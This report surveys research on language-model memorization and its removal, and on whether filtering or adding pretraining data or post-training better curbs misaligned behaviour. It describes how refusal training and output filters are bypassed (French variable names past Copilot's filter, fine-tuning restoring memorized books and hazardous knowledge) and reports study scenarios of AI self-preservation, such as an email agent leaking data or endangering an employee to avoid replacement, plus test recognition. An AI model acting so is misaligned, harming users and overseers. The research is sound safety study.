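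The filter for the Pile took up only 1.6 gigabytes, partly because it left out rare text. It would therefore not block a private record with three copies. A filter that recorded every ten-token sequence would take up 40.5 gigabytes and block more harmless phrases.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that blocks suggestions if about 150 characters match public code. In 2022 the filter blocked a well-known function from the video game *Quake* when Ippolito and colleagues asked for it directly, but let the function through when the variable names were in French. Some of Copilot's ordinary suggestions also passed the filter because their capitalization or spacing differed from the original code.

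### What refusal training leaves in the model

Companies also train their chatbots not to recite long passages from copyrighted books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for excerpts, it wrote new text that never matched a book for more than 26 words in a row.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on books by one author. Afterwards, all three models reproduced text from books by unrelated authors, sometimes more than 460 words in a row. The fine-tuning data did not contain those books, so the text must have come from the models' earlier training.

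On average, about 49% of the words in the unrelated books fell inside a matching run of at least five words, but more than three-quarters of those words were in runs of fewer than ten, some of which may be common phrases. The evidence is much clearer in extreme cases such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book.

The three models also tended to recite the same books. The share of each book that a model reproduced had a correlation of at least 0.90 between every pair of models. The most likely reason is that the companies trained on much of the same text. The models also memorized more of the popular books, which fits the evidence that text is memorized more when it appears more often in the training data.

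These results show that alignment training had mostly hidden the books rather than removed them. Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct check because Meta released it both before and after the training that made it an assistant. By the same five-word measure, the earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book, with one unbroken run of 2,680 words. The assistant reproduced 10% to 25%, and fine-tuning raised this to between 50% and 80%. The figure did not return to its original level, so alignment training might have removed some of the text, but most of it was still there. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories, however, brought back very little.

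Gemini also has an output filter. For several books, including *Sapiens* and *The Da Vinci Code*, it sometimes returned an empty answer and named the book it had matched. Yet over many attempts, the fine-tuned Gemini produced runs of more than 50 words that together covered 42% of *Sapiens*. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books for comparison. That is plausible, but a filter could also match passages to titles using stored hashes.

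Hidden memorized text could matter in court. In 2025 two American courts ruled that training on books was fair use, partly because they had seen no evidence that the models reproduced those books. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence of reproduction could weaken the fair use defence.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows particular training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, describe the usual objective as a sum of two losses:

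total loss = forget loss on the text to remove + α × ordinary loss on text to keep

The second term protects the model's other abilities, and α sets its weight. The forget loss can take several forms. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, so that training makes the text less probable. It has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model if it goes on too long. SimNPO also lowers the text's probability, but its updates shrink as the text becomes improbable. A third option trains the model to answer "I don't know".

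Hubble is well suited to testing these methods because its standard models provide a target to match. Wei and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and selected biographies and book passages with 256 copies each. They tried to remove half of these texts and keep the other half. None of the three methods they tested succeeded. All three weakened the model's memory of the texts to be removed, but also of the similar texts it was supposed to keep. The overall pattern was the same when they used those similar texts as the protected set.

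Three of the Hubble researchers later worked on a more precise method. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, start from the observation that only some tokens in a memorized passage are specific to it. Their method has four steps:

- Run the model over the passage and record the probability it gives to each token.
- Select the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities. These tend to be names, dates and other details, while the rest are mostly common words and punctuation.
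- Write a target for every position. At the selected positions, the memorized token gets a probability of zero. At the others, the model's original probabilities stay the same.
- Train the model to match these targets.

The unchanged positions serve the same purpose as the second loss term, so the developer doesn't need a separate set of text to keep. The table shows results for Hubble's biographies. Overlap measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. MMLU is the multiple-choice benchmark described earlier.

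| Model | Overlap with the biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.000 | 50.1% |
| After RMU, one of the methods Wei and colleagues tested | 0.850 | 50.9% |
| After gradient ascent | 0.394 | 50.3% |
| After SHRED | 0.113 | 51.2% |
| Never trained on the biographies | 0.119 | 51.5% |

SHRED almost exactly matches the overlap of the model that never saw the biographies. This measure is of little use for Hubble's book passages, because the overlap was only 0.197 before unlearning, compared with 0.169 for the model that never saw them.

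SHRED also seems to damage the model's recall of similar texts, which was the main problem in the earlier tests. MMLU can't detect this damage, but another benchmark uses questions about invented authors. On that benchmark, the average probability the model gave to correct answers about authors it should have remembered fell from 0.99 to 0.74.

One published example also raises doubts about how much the model forgot. When asked for the birth date of an invented author born on June 9, 1951, the model answered March 25, 1951 after SHRED. Hu and colleagues count this as forgotten, although the year is right. A model that had never seen this author answered 1971. The matching year could be a coincidence, but further training gave similar evidence. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 40 of the 400 removed questions and answers. Scores on the removed material then rose by 0.05 in a model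 that had never seen any of it before, 0.15 after SHRED and 0.67 after RMU. SHRED therefore leaves much less of the material in the model than RMU does, but probably still leaves some.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data can bring back the removed text, even if that data doesn't include it.

### Whether repeated text is harder to remove

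The tests by Wei and colleagues don't show how repetition affects removal, because every text they tried to remove had 256 copies. Krishnan and colleagues varied repetition by training small models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with some people's biographies included ten times as often, in different wordings. They then used gradient ascent to remove facts such as a person's employer from the models.

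In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about the employer fell below 20% for both groups. But when given the start of a biography to continue, the model scored about 20 percentage points higher on the people it had seen more often. The gap in accuracy between answering questions and completing biographies was wider in larger models, so testing only with questions would overstate forgetting the most in the largest models.

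Training the model to say "I don't know" removed almost none of what it had memorized. The model stopped answering the questions, but its score for completing biographies never fell below 98%.

Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect of frequency in OLMo-7B with real facts, such as the capitals of countries. The frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often in the training data as the rare ones, and they were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped giving the right answer to a question about a frequent fact, it could still judge whether the fact was true almost as well as before.

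*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) seems to disagree in part. It compared examples repeated once, 10 times and 100 times, and reports slightly better results for the more repeated ones, which it attributes to unlearning being less likely to overshoot on them. Overshooting makes a text less probable than if the model had never seen it, which can reveal that the text was in the training data. The paper still describes the repeated examples as harder.

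Frequent facts therefore seem harder to remove, but the evidence that this is also true of exact copies of long passages is weaker. Researchers could test this directly with Hubble by unlearning passages with 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies and comparing the results.

### Output vector editing

Some methods change a few neurons instead of training the whole model. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, work on the feed-forward layers, where each neuron has an activation a, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector v. The layer's output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions:

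output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each vector makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Switching off a neuron would remove all of these effects at once, so the method edits the vector instead. Given a prompt and the text that the model recites after it, the method works as follows:

- At each position in the recited text, skipping punctuation and very common words, the program finds up to five layers that most favour the memorized token. In each layer, it picks up to five neurons that contribute strongly to the output and have a large effect on that token.
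- It works out how to change those neurons' vectors so that they push against the memorized token, while changing their effect on every other token as little as possible.
- It chooses the position where this would weaken the memorized token most for the size of the change, and edits the vectors there.
- It repeats the search on the edited model until it has made five vector updates.

The program can't always make the change it wants without affecting other tokens. It asks for a push 20 times as strong as the original in the opposite direction, but achieves only a fraction c of the change, which depends on the token:

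new push = old push × (1 − 21c)

If c is 0.2, the neuron switches from promoting the memorized token to suppressing it 3.2 times as strongly, but if c is 0.02, it still promotes the token with 58% of its original strength. In a simpler version that edits only one position, all 28 passages where c was typically below 0.05 remained recoverable. The main version therefore looks for positions where an edit will work.

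Hakimi and colleagues tested the method on 634 passages that OLMo-7B recites, each 20 tokens long, and compared it with an earlier editing method called REVS. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 outputs closely matched it. The last column of the table shows how often the edited model failed to predict the same tokens in other sentences where they were correct and the original model had predicted them.

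| Method | Average updates per passage | Still recoverable | New errors on the same tokens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, up to 5 updates | 5 | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Output vector editing, up to 20 updates | 19 | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 376 | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Stronger editing leaves fewer passages recoverable but damages more of the model's other predictions. For example, if the library's notice ended in "counter", the edited model might also fail to predict "counter" in a sentence about a kitchen. After a single edit, the damage hardly shows on general tests, where accuracy changes by less than 0.4 percentage points.

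The damage builds up as a developer removes more passages. With up to five updates per passage, removing 50 passages raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.6 to about 18. Removing 100 raised it to about 69 on average, though the increase ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. Accuracy on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, fell by 15 points after 100 removals. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.1 after 100 removals, but 26% of the passages were still recoverable, compared with 3.7% for the new method. On three other models, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than the new method.

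Hakimi and colleagues claim only that their method suppresses a passage after a known prompt, not that it removes the information. A different prompt might still make the model produce the passage.

### Why memorized text is hard to separate from language ability

Removing a memorized passage would be easy if a model kept each one in its own group of neurons. Ghosal and colleagues tested this idea on models trained in the usual way, using the same repeated children's stories as in their small test of memorization sinks. In a second version, they attached random token sequences to the repeated stories. They then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text, and switched those neurons off.

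One method worked well on the random sequences but poorly on the ordinary stories. With both methods, trying to remove the stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than trying to remove the random sequences did. A likely explanation is that a memorized story shares its grammar, vocabulary and plot patterns with other stories, so the model can store it by slightly adjusting the features it already uses for ordinary text. Ghosal and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that standard training favours this over storing the text separately. The sinks are meant to avoid this problem.

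*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* gives another reason why memorized text is hard to remove. While a model was reproducing a passage, the Stanford researchers replaced parts of its internal representation of the prompt with values from unrelated text. This changed some of the reproduced tokens, but the model still produced others correctly, apparently through ordinary prediction. So the weights don't necessarily contain a complete copy of the passage that a developer could find and delete. The unlearning methods the researchers tested often left the text retrievable and also made the model worse.

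Recitation can, however, be partly separated from a model's other abilities, and it seems easier to separate from reasoning than from factual knowledge. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit that doesn't need a list of passages to remove. It uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. High-curvature directions mostly support abilities that many texts share, while low-curvature directions contribute more to recitation. Keeping mainly the high-curvature directions greatly reduced recitation. The model mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied text, but it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory.

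### Handling removal requests

Developers need some way to remove or block memorized text that they discover only after training. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and requests can arrive at any time. Retraining a model for each request isn't realistic. The Hubble models took about 200,000 GPU-hours in total, more than four months on the team's 64 GPUs, and frontier models take far more.

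An output filter is the quickest fix for a model that runs on the company's own servers, and it leaves the weights unchanged. It suits access keys and phone numbers particularly well, because a copy with one wrong digit is usually useless. The filter must ignore spacing and other formatting when matching text. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it must also filter the output of their versions, since fine-tuning can undo trained refusals.

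A filter offers little protection for an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. The developer has to change the weights before release, and can use unlearning or editing to remove a few known passages from a finished model. SHRED also works fairly well for repeated removal requests. Over three rounds of removals on the invented authors, the model's score for general ability fell by 0.08 with SHRED, compared with about 0.15 with two older methods. But the losses add up, so a developer should also delete each text from the training data before training the next model.

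## Data changes and post-training compared for misaligned behaviour

A developer can search the training data for a leaked phone number, but when a model deceives its users, usually no single document is responsible. The behaviour could come from thousands of texts, including novels about rogue computers and research papers on AI risk. The developer can filter out such text before training, add text in which AI systems behave well, or leave the data unchanged and correct the model in post-training.

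### Filtering or adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, directly compared the two changes to the data. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model trained on unfiltered text. Another trained on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, dropping about 9% of the web documents. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

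The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Articles and podcasts were the source for 2,671 questions, and the synthetic documents describe situations like those in these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect generalizes.

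All four models then got the same post-training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after it. For the tests after post-training, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Before, article questions | Before, textbook questions | After, article questions | After, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
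| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned behaviour much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to the textbook questions. Doing both helped only slightly more than adding good examples alone. With both changes, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the article questions was 7% after post-training.

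The third row is harder to explain, because documents about misaligned AI made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, yet after post-training this model did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. When they added the same kind of documents only near the end of training, the rate after post-training was 42% or 43%, so timing matters a great deal.

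These results come from choosing between two written options, which is much easier than noticing a chance to misbehave during a long task and turning it down. Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't show a preference for misaligned actions. This model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers tested both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the improvement in the other models could therefore come from choosing more by content and less by position.

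The drop from 45% to 31% may not come entirely from removing bad portrayals of AI, because filtering changed the training data in two other ways. The filter also removed a good deal of ordinary text on software, science and the military. Tice and colleagues then replaced the deleted documents by resampling from what was left, so the filtered model's 500 billion tokens of web text included only 453.5 billion unique ones. By the formula from Chai and Xiong, this little repetition should hardly affect held-out loss, although the formula can't predict effects on behaviour.

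### Would semantic deduplication remove the added documents?

The added documents are highly repetitive in meaning. Each of the 2,671 article scenarios has about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action, in forms such as news stories, lecture transcripts and film plots. Exact matching and MinHash would keep nearly all of them because the wording differs.

A strict filter that compares meanings could delete many of these documents, because with 2,800 on one scenario, most will have a close neighbour. No published experiment appears to test this, so this argument is inference. In the extreme case, the filter would keep one document per scenario. At an average of about 740 tokens per document, that would leave 2 million of the 5.5 billion tokens, probably too few to have much effect among 500 billion tokens of other text.

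Milder thinning might do no harm. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of these documents, about a tenth of the full amount, at the very end of training and got the same 9% after post-training. When Slocum and colleagues taught a model a plausible false fact, they found that the variety of documents mattered more than their number. A filter that removed close rewordings but kept each scenario in several formats might therefore preserve most of the benefit.

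A developer can keep deduplication from removing the documents by adding them afterwards. Natural text is harder to protect. Stories about rogue AI often retell a few plots, so a semantic filter would remove some of them, along with any repeated examples of good AI behaviour. This could make the finished model either more or less misaligned.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge than against bad behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total, from a deduplicated web corpus. In a second version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents in the midtraining data and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took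 less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters, were trained on 550 billion tokens, and were tested with questions on related but harmless biology. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 updates, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training defences. Circuit breaking, one such defence, disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It protected against hostile prompts about as well as filtering did, but it quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.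 The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it, for example in the abstract of a scientific paper. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, and combining it with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer. Real attackers could also train for longer, although O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be hard to get. The documents and questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

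Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text were less successful, and sometimes left models easier to manipulate with hostile prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because knowledge and behaviour depend on the data in different ways. A laboratory procedure is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily reconstruct it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime needs no precise information, and a model can learn it from almost any text. A model may also need some examples of bad behaviour to recognize and avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the modest effect of filtering out AI discussion.

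### Teaching a model the reasons for its rules

Added documents can also describe the particular behaviour a developer wants. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model on many synthetic documents discussing its model spec, a document that sets out how it should behave. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of good behaviour.

Training on explanatory documents before fine-tuning is meant to settle how a model generalizes from examples that fit more than one explanation. In a toy experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things.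 After fine-tuning, the copy trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

They also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The spec explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down leads to poor judgement. Training on documents about the spec, then on simple conversations, cut the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning alone, on answers with written-out reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone was also much less effective than the combination.

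The content of the spec mattered too. When it contained only rules, Qwen2.5 misread its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Splitting the rules into many more detailed ones lowered this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind them lowered it to 2%. These versions were the same length, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same result, but this advantage shrank as the fine-tuning data grew. When Qwen3 was fine-tuned on enough answers with reasoning, it did about as well without the documents, and misalignment was close to zero either way. Li and colleagues accept that the method might therefore add little to the large-scale reasoning training that companies use, although a harder test might still show a difference.

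### When later training overrides the documents

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which alignment midtraining fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice.

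When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The effect was smaller in the reverse experiment. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

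The imbalance is less extreme than it looks, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives. Only the 164 showed which motive to follow, and they all pointed to the same one. The fine-tuning also went through the examples more than once. Still, real post-training data contains mistakes and mixed incentives, and the developer may not notice the damage. The altered model continued to describe and endorse the charter in conversation about as often as the original, so a chat about values would not have revealed that its decisions had changed.

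In another test, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents covering all seven of the charter's clauses, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The benefit shrank when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone applying them. This is a serious weakness because such documents are meant to cover situations that a developer can't demonstrate.

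The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In Gemma 4 26B, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 with reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning. In a version with reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. Most of these experiments used one training run per setting, in an invented world. Companies may also have better methods than the public ones the researchers copied.

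OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test closer to commercial practice. The company used about 340 million tokens of documents published by Tice and colleagues to train a model similar in size to its o4-mini. It trained one version on the good examples, one on the bad examples and one on neither, then gave all three the same reasoning training, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than before.

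In more realistic tests, the gaps mostly disappeared. The version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones scored about the same on most chat tests, and both did at least as well as the version without documents. All three had similar average scores on tasks where the models acted as agents. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. This could also explain why documents about misaligned AI seemed to help after post-training in the earlier experiment.

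Constitutional midtraining, which uses documents about a company's constitution for its models, has also had mixed results. Baines and colleagues describe a study in which the documents helped in several settings but had weaker effects after fine-tuning when a model had to resist pressure or resolve a conflict.

### Documents compared with questions and answers

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied concern for animal welfare because companies' own training rarely covers it, which would make the effect of the added data easier to see. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 3,000 synthetic documents favouring animal welfare, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On 26 test questions about animals, graded by another model, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%.

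They then fine-tuned both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%. The model trained on documents had lost much of its initial gain, while the other had improved for reasons the researchers can't fully explain.

This is weak evidence that documents are a better format than questions and answers. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training text and the answers only 0.19 million, so the model trained on documents had about 27 times as much to learn from. The experiment is more informative about persistence, since even this advantage disappeared after a modest amount of unrelated training.

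Brazilek and Tidmarsh varied the institutions and subjects in the documents but deliberately reused phrases about welfare, hoping to strengthen the association. Measured with an embedding model, the documents were more than twice as similar to one another as the question-and-answer pairs were. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this similarity might help a value survive later training. The scores give little support for this, but a fair test would need an equally long set of more varied documents.

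### The case for post-training

Post-training works directly on the behaviour. A developer can show the model what to do, test the result and try again without repeating pretraining. In the experiment with trading crews, fine-tuning on examples of five clauses taught those clauses fully, whether or not the model had first read about them. A few million tokens can be enough, as with the ethical-advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why*.

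The comparison by Tice and colleagues is a poor test of what post-training can do, because their safety data mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic language, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The added documents covered the test scenarios closely. OLMo 2 7B, a finished model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time on the same article questions and instruction, slightly less often than their best model trained on unfiltered text with added documents. OLMo 2 also differs in its pretraining, so this doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, but it shows that a model can do well without documents of this kind. GPT-5.2, which had far more alignment training, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time.

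The strongest evidence comes from *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The OpenAI researchers wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small share of these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training without them. Neither model had trained on synthetic documents meant to bring out these traits. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests for deception and cheating on tasks.

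The improvement also spread between subjects. Training only on health conversations reduced deception and cheating elsewhere, and training without any health or science conversations still improved answers about health. These results are evidence against the common objection that post-training teaches a model to behave only in situations like the training examples. The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, but remained just as responsive to prompts asking for helpful behaviour.

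A count of 44 out of 53 doesn't show how large the improvements were. The evidence on harmful fine-tuning is also weaker than the rest. The model with trait training resisted bad medical data better than the comparison model, but the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might provide some of the same protection.

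Post-training has a better record than data changes on realistic tests. In OpenAI's experiment with documents, scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, even though this training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning rather than safety. The documents made less difference than the extra training. The best argument for adding documents is that they can make post-training cheaper and help it generalize when examples are scarce, as in the experiments with model specs, but there is little evidence that they can replace it.

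### Persistence, cost and side effects

Filtering out knowledge has the longest-lasting effect, because later training has to teach the missing facts from the beginning. Good behaviour learned from added documents is less likely to last. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. But when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and neither filtering nor adding documents protected them consistently. In the animal-welfare experiment, harmless data undid much of the effect. That experiment used far fewer documents and added them to a model that had already had post-training, and either difference could explain why its results faded sooner.

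The cost of changing the data depends mainly on when the change happens. Filtering pretraining data is cheap, but the developer has to train a new model to benefit from it. For the models in this comparison, that took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000, and a frontier model would cost far more. Synthetic documents cost about $500 per billion tokens to generate, and a developer can add them after pretraining. The next table shows what happened when Tice and colleagues added documents about aligned AI at different times. The misalignment figures are for article questions, and the last column is an average over seven tests of general ability.

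| When the documents were added | Added tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 34% | 49% |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% | 45% |
| During midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% | 47% |
| In a short stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% | 47% |

The short final stage helped as much as adding documents throughout training, with a tenth of the documents and a smaller loss of general ability. It is also easy to reverse, since the developer can return to the checkpoint saved just before that stage. Each version was trained only once, so differences of a couple of points in ability may be noise.

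Post-training is the easiest to revise, which helps a company that keeps its weights private. For an open model this is also a weakness, because anyone can train the model further. Knowledge that a filter removed is much harder to restore, but a company can supply it when needed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version of the model with access to a database of the missing material.

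All three options can change more than the developer intended. Filters delete harmless documents along with harmful ones. Documents about AI safety might teach a model to recognize tests, which would improve its test scores without improving its behaviour. OpenAI lists this as a possibility for future work to check.

Training on one value can also affect others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one value at a time and measured the effect on dozens of others. The similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (correlation 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activations as it applied each value was a better predictor (0.45), but left most of the variation unexplained. They also cite a case in which training for empathy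 made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer therefore has to test a wide range of behaviour after each change, including behaviour that seems unrelated.
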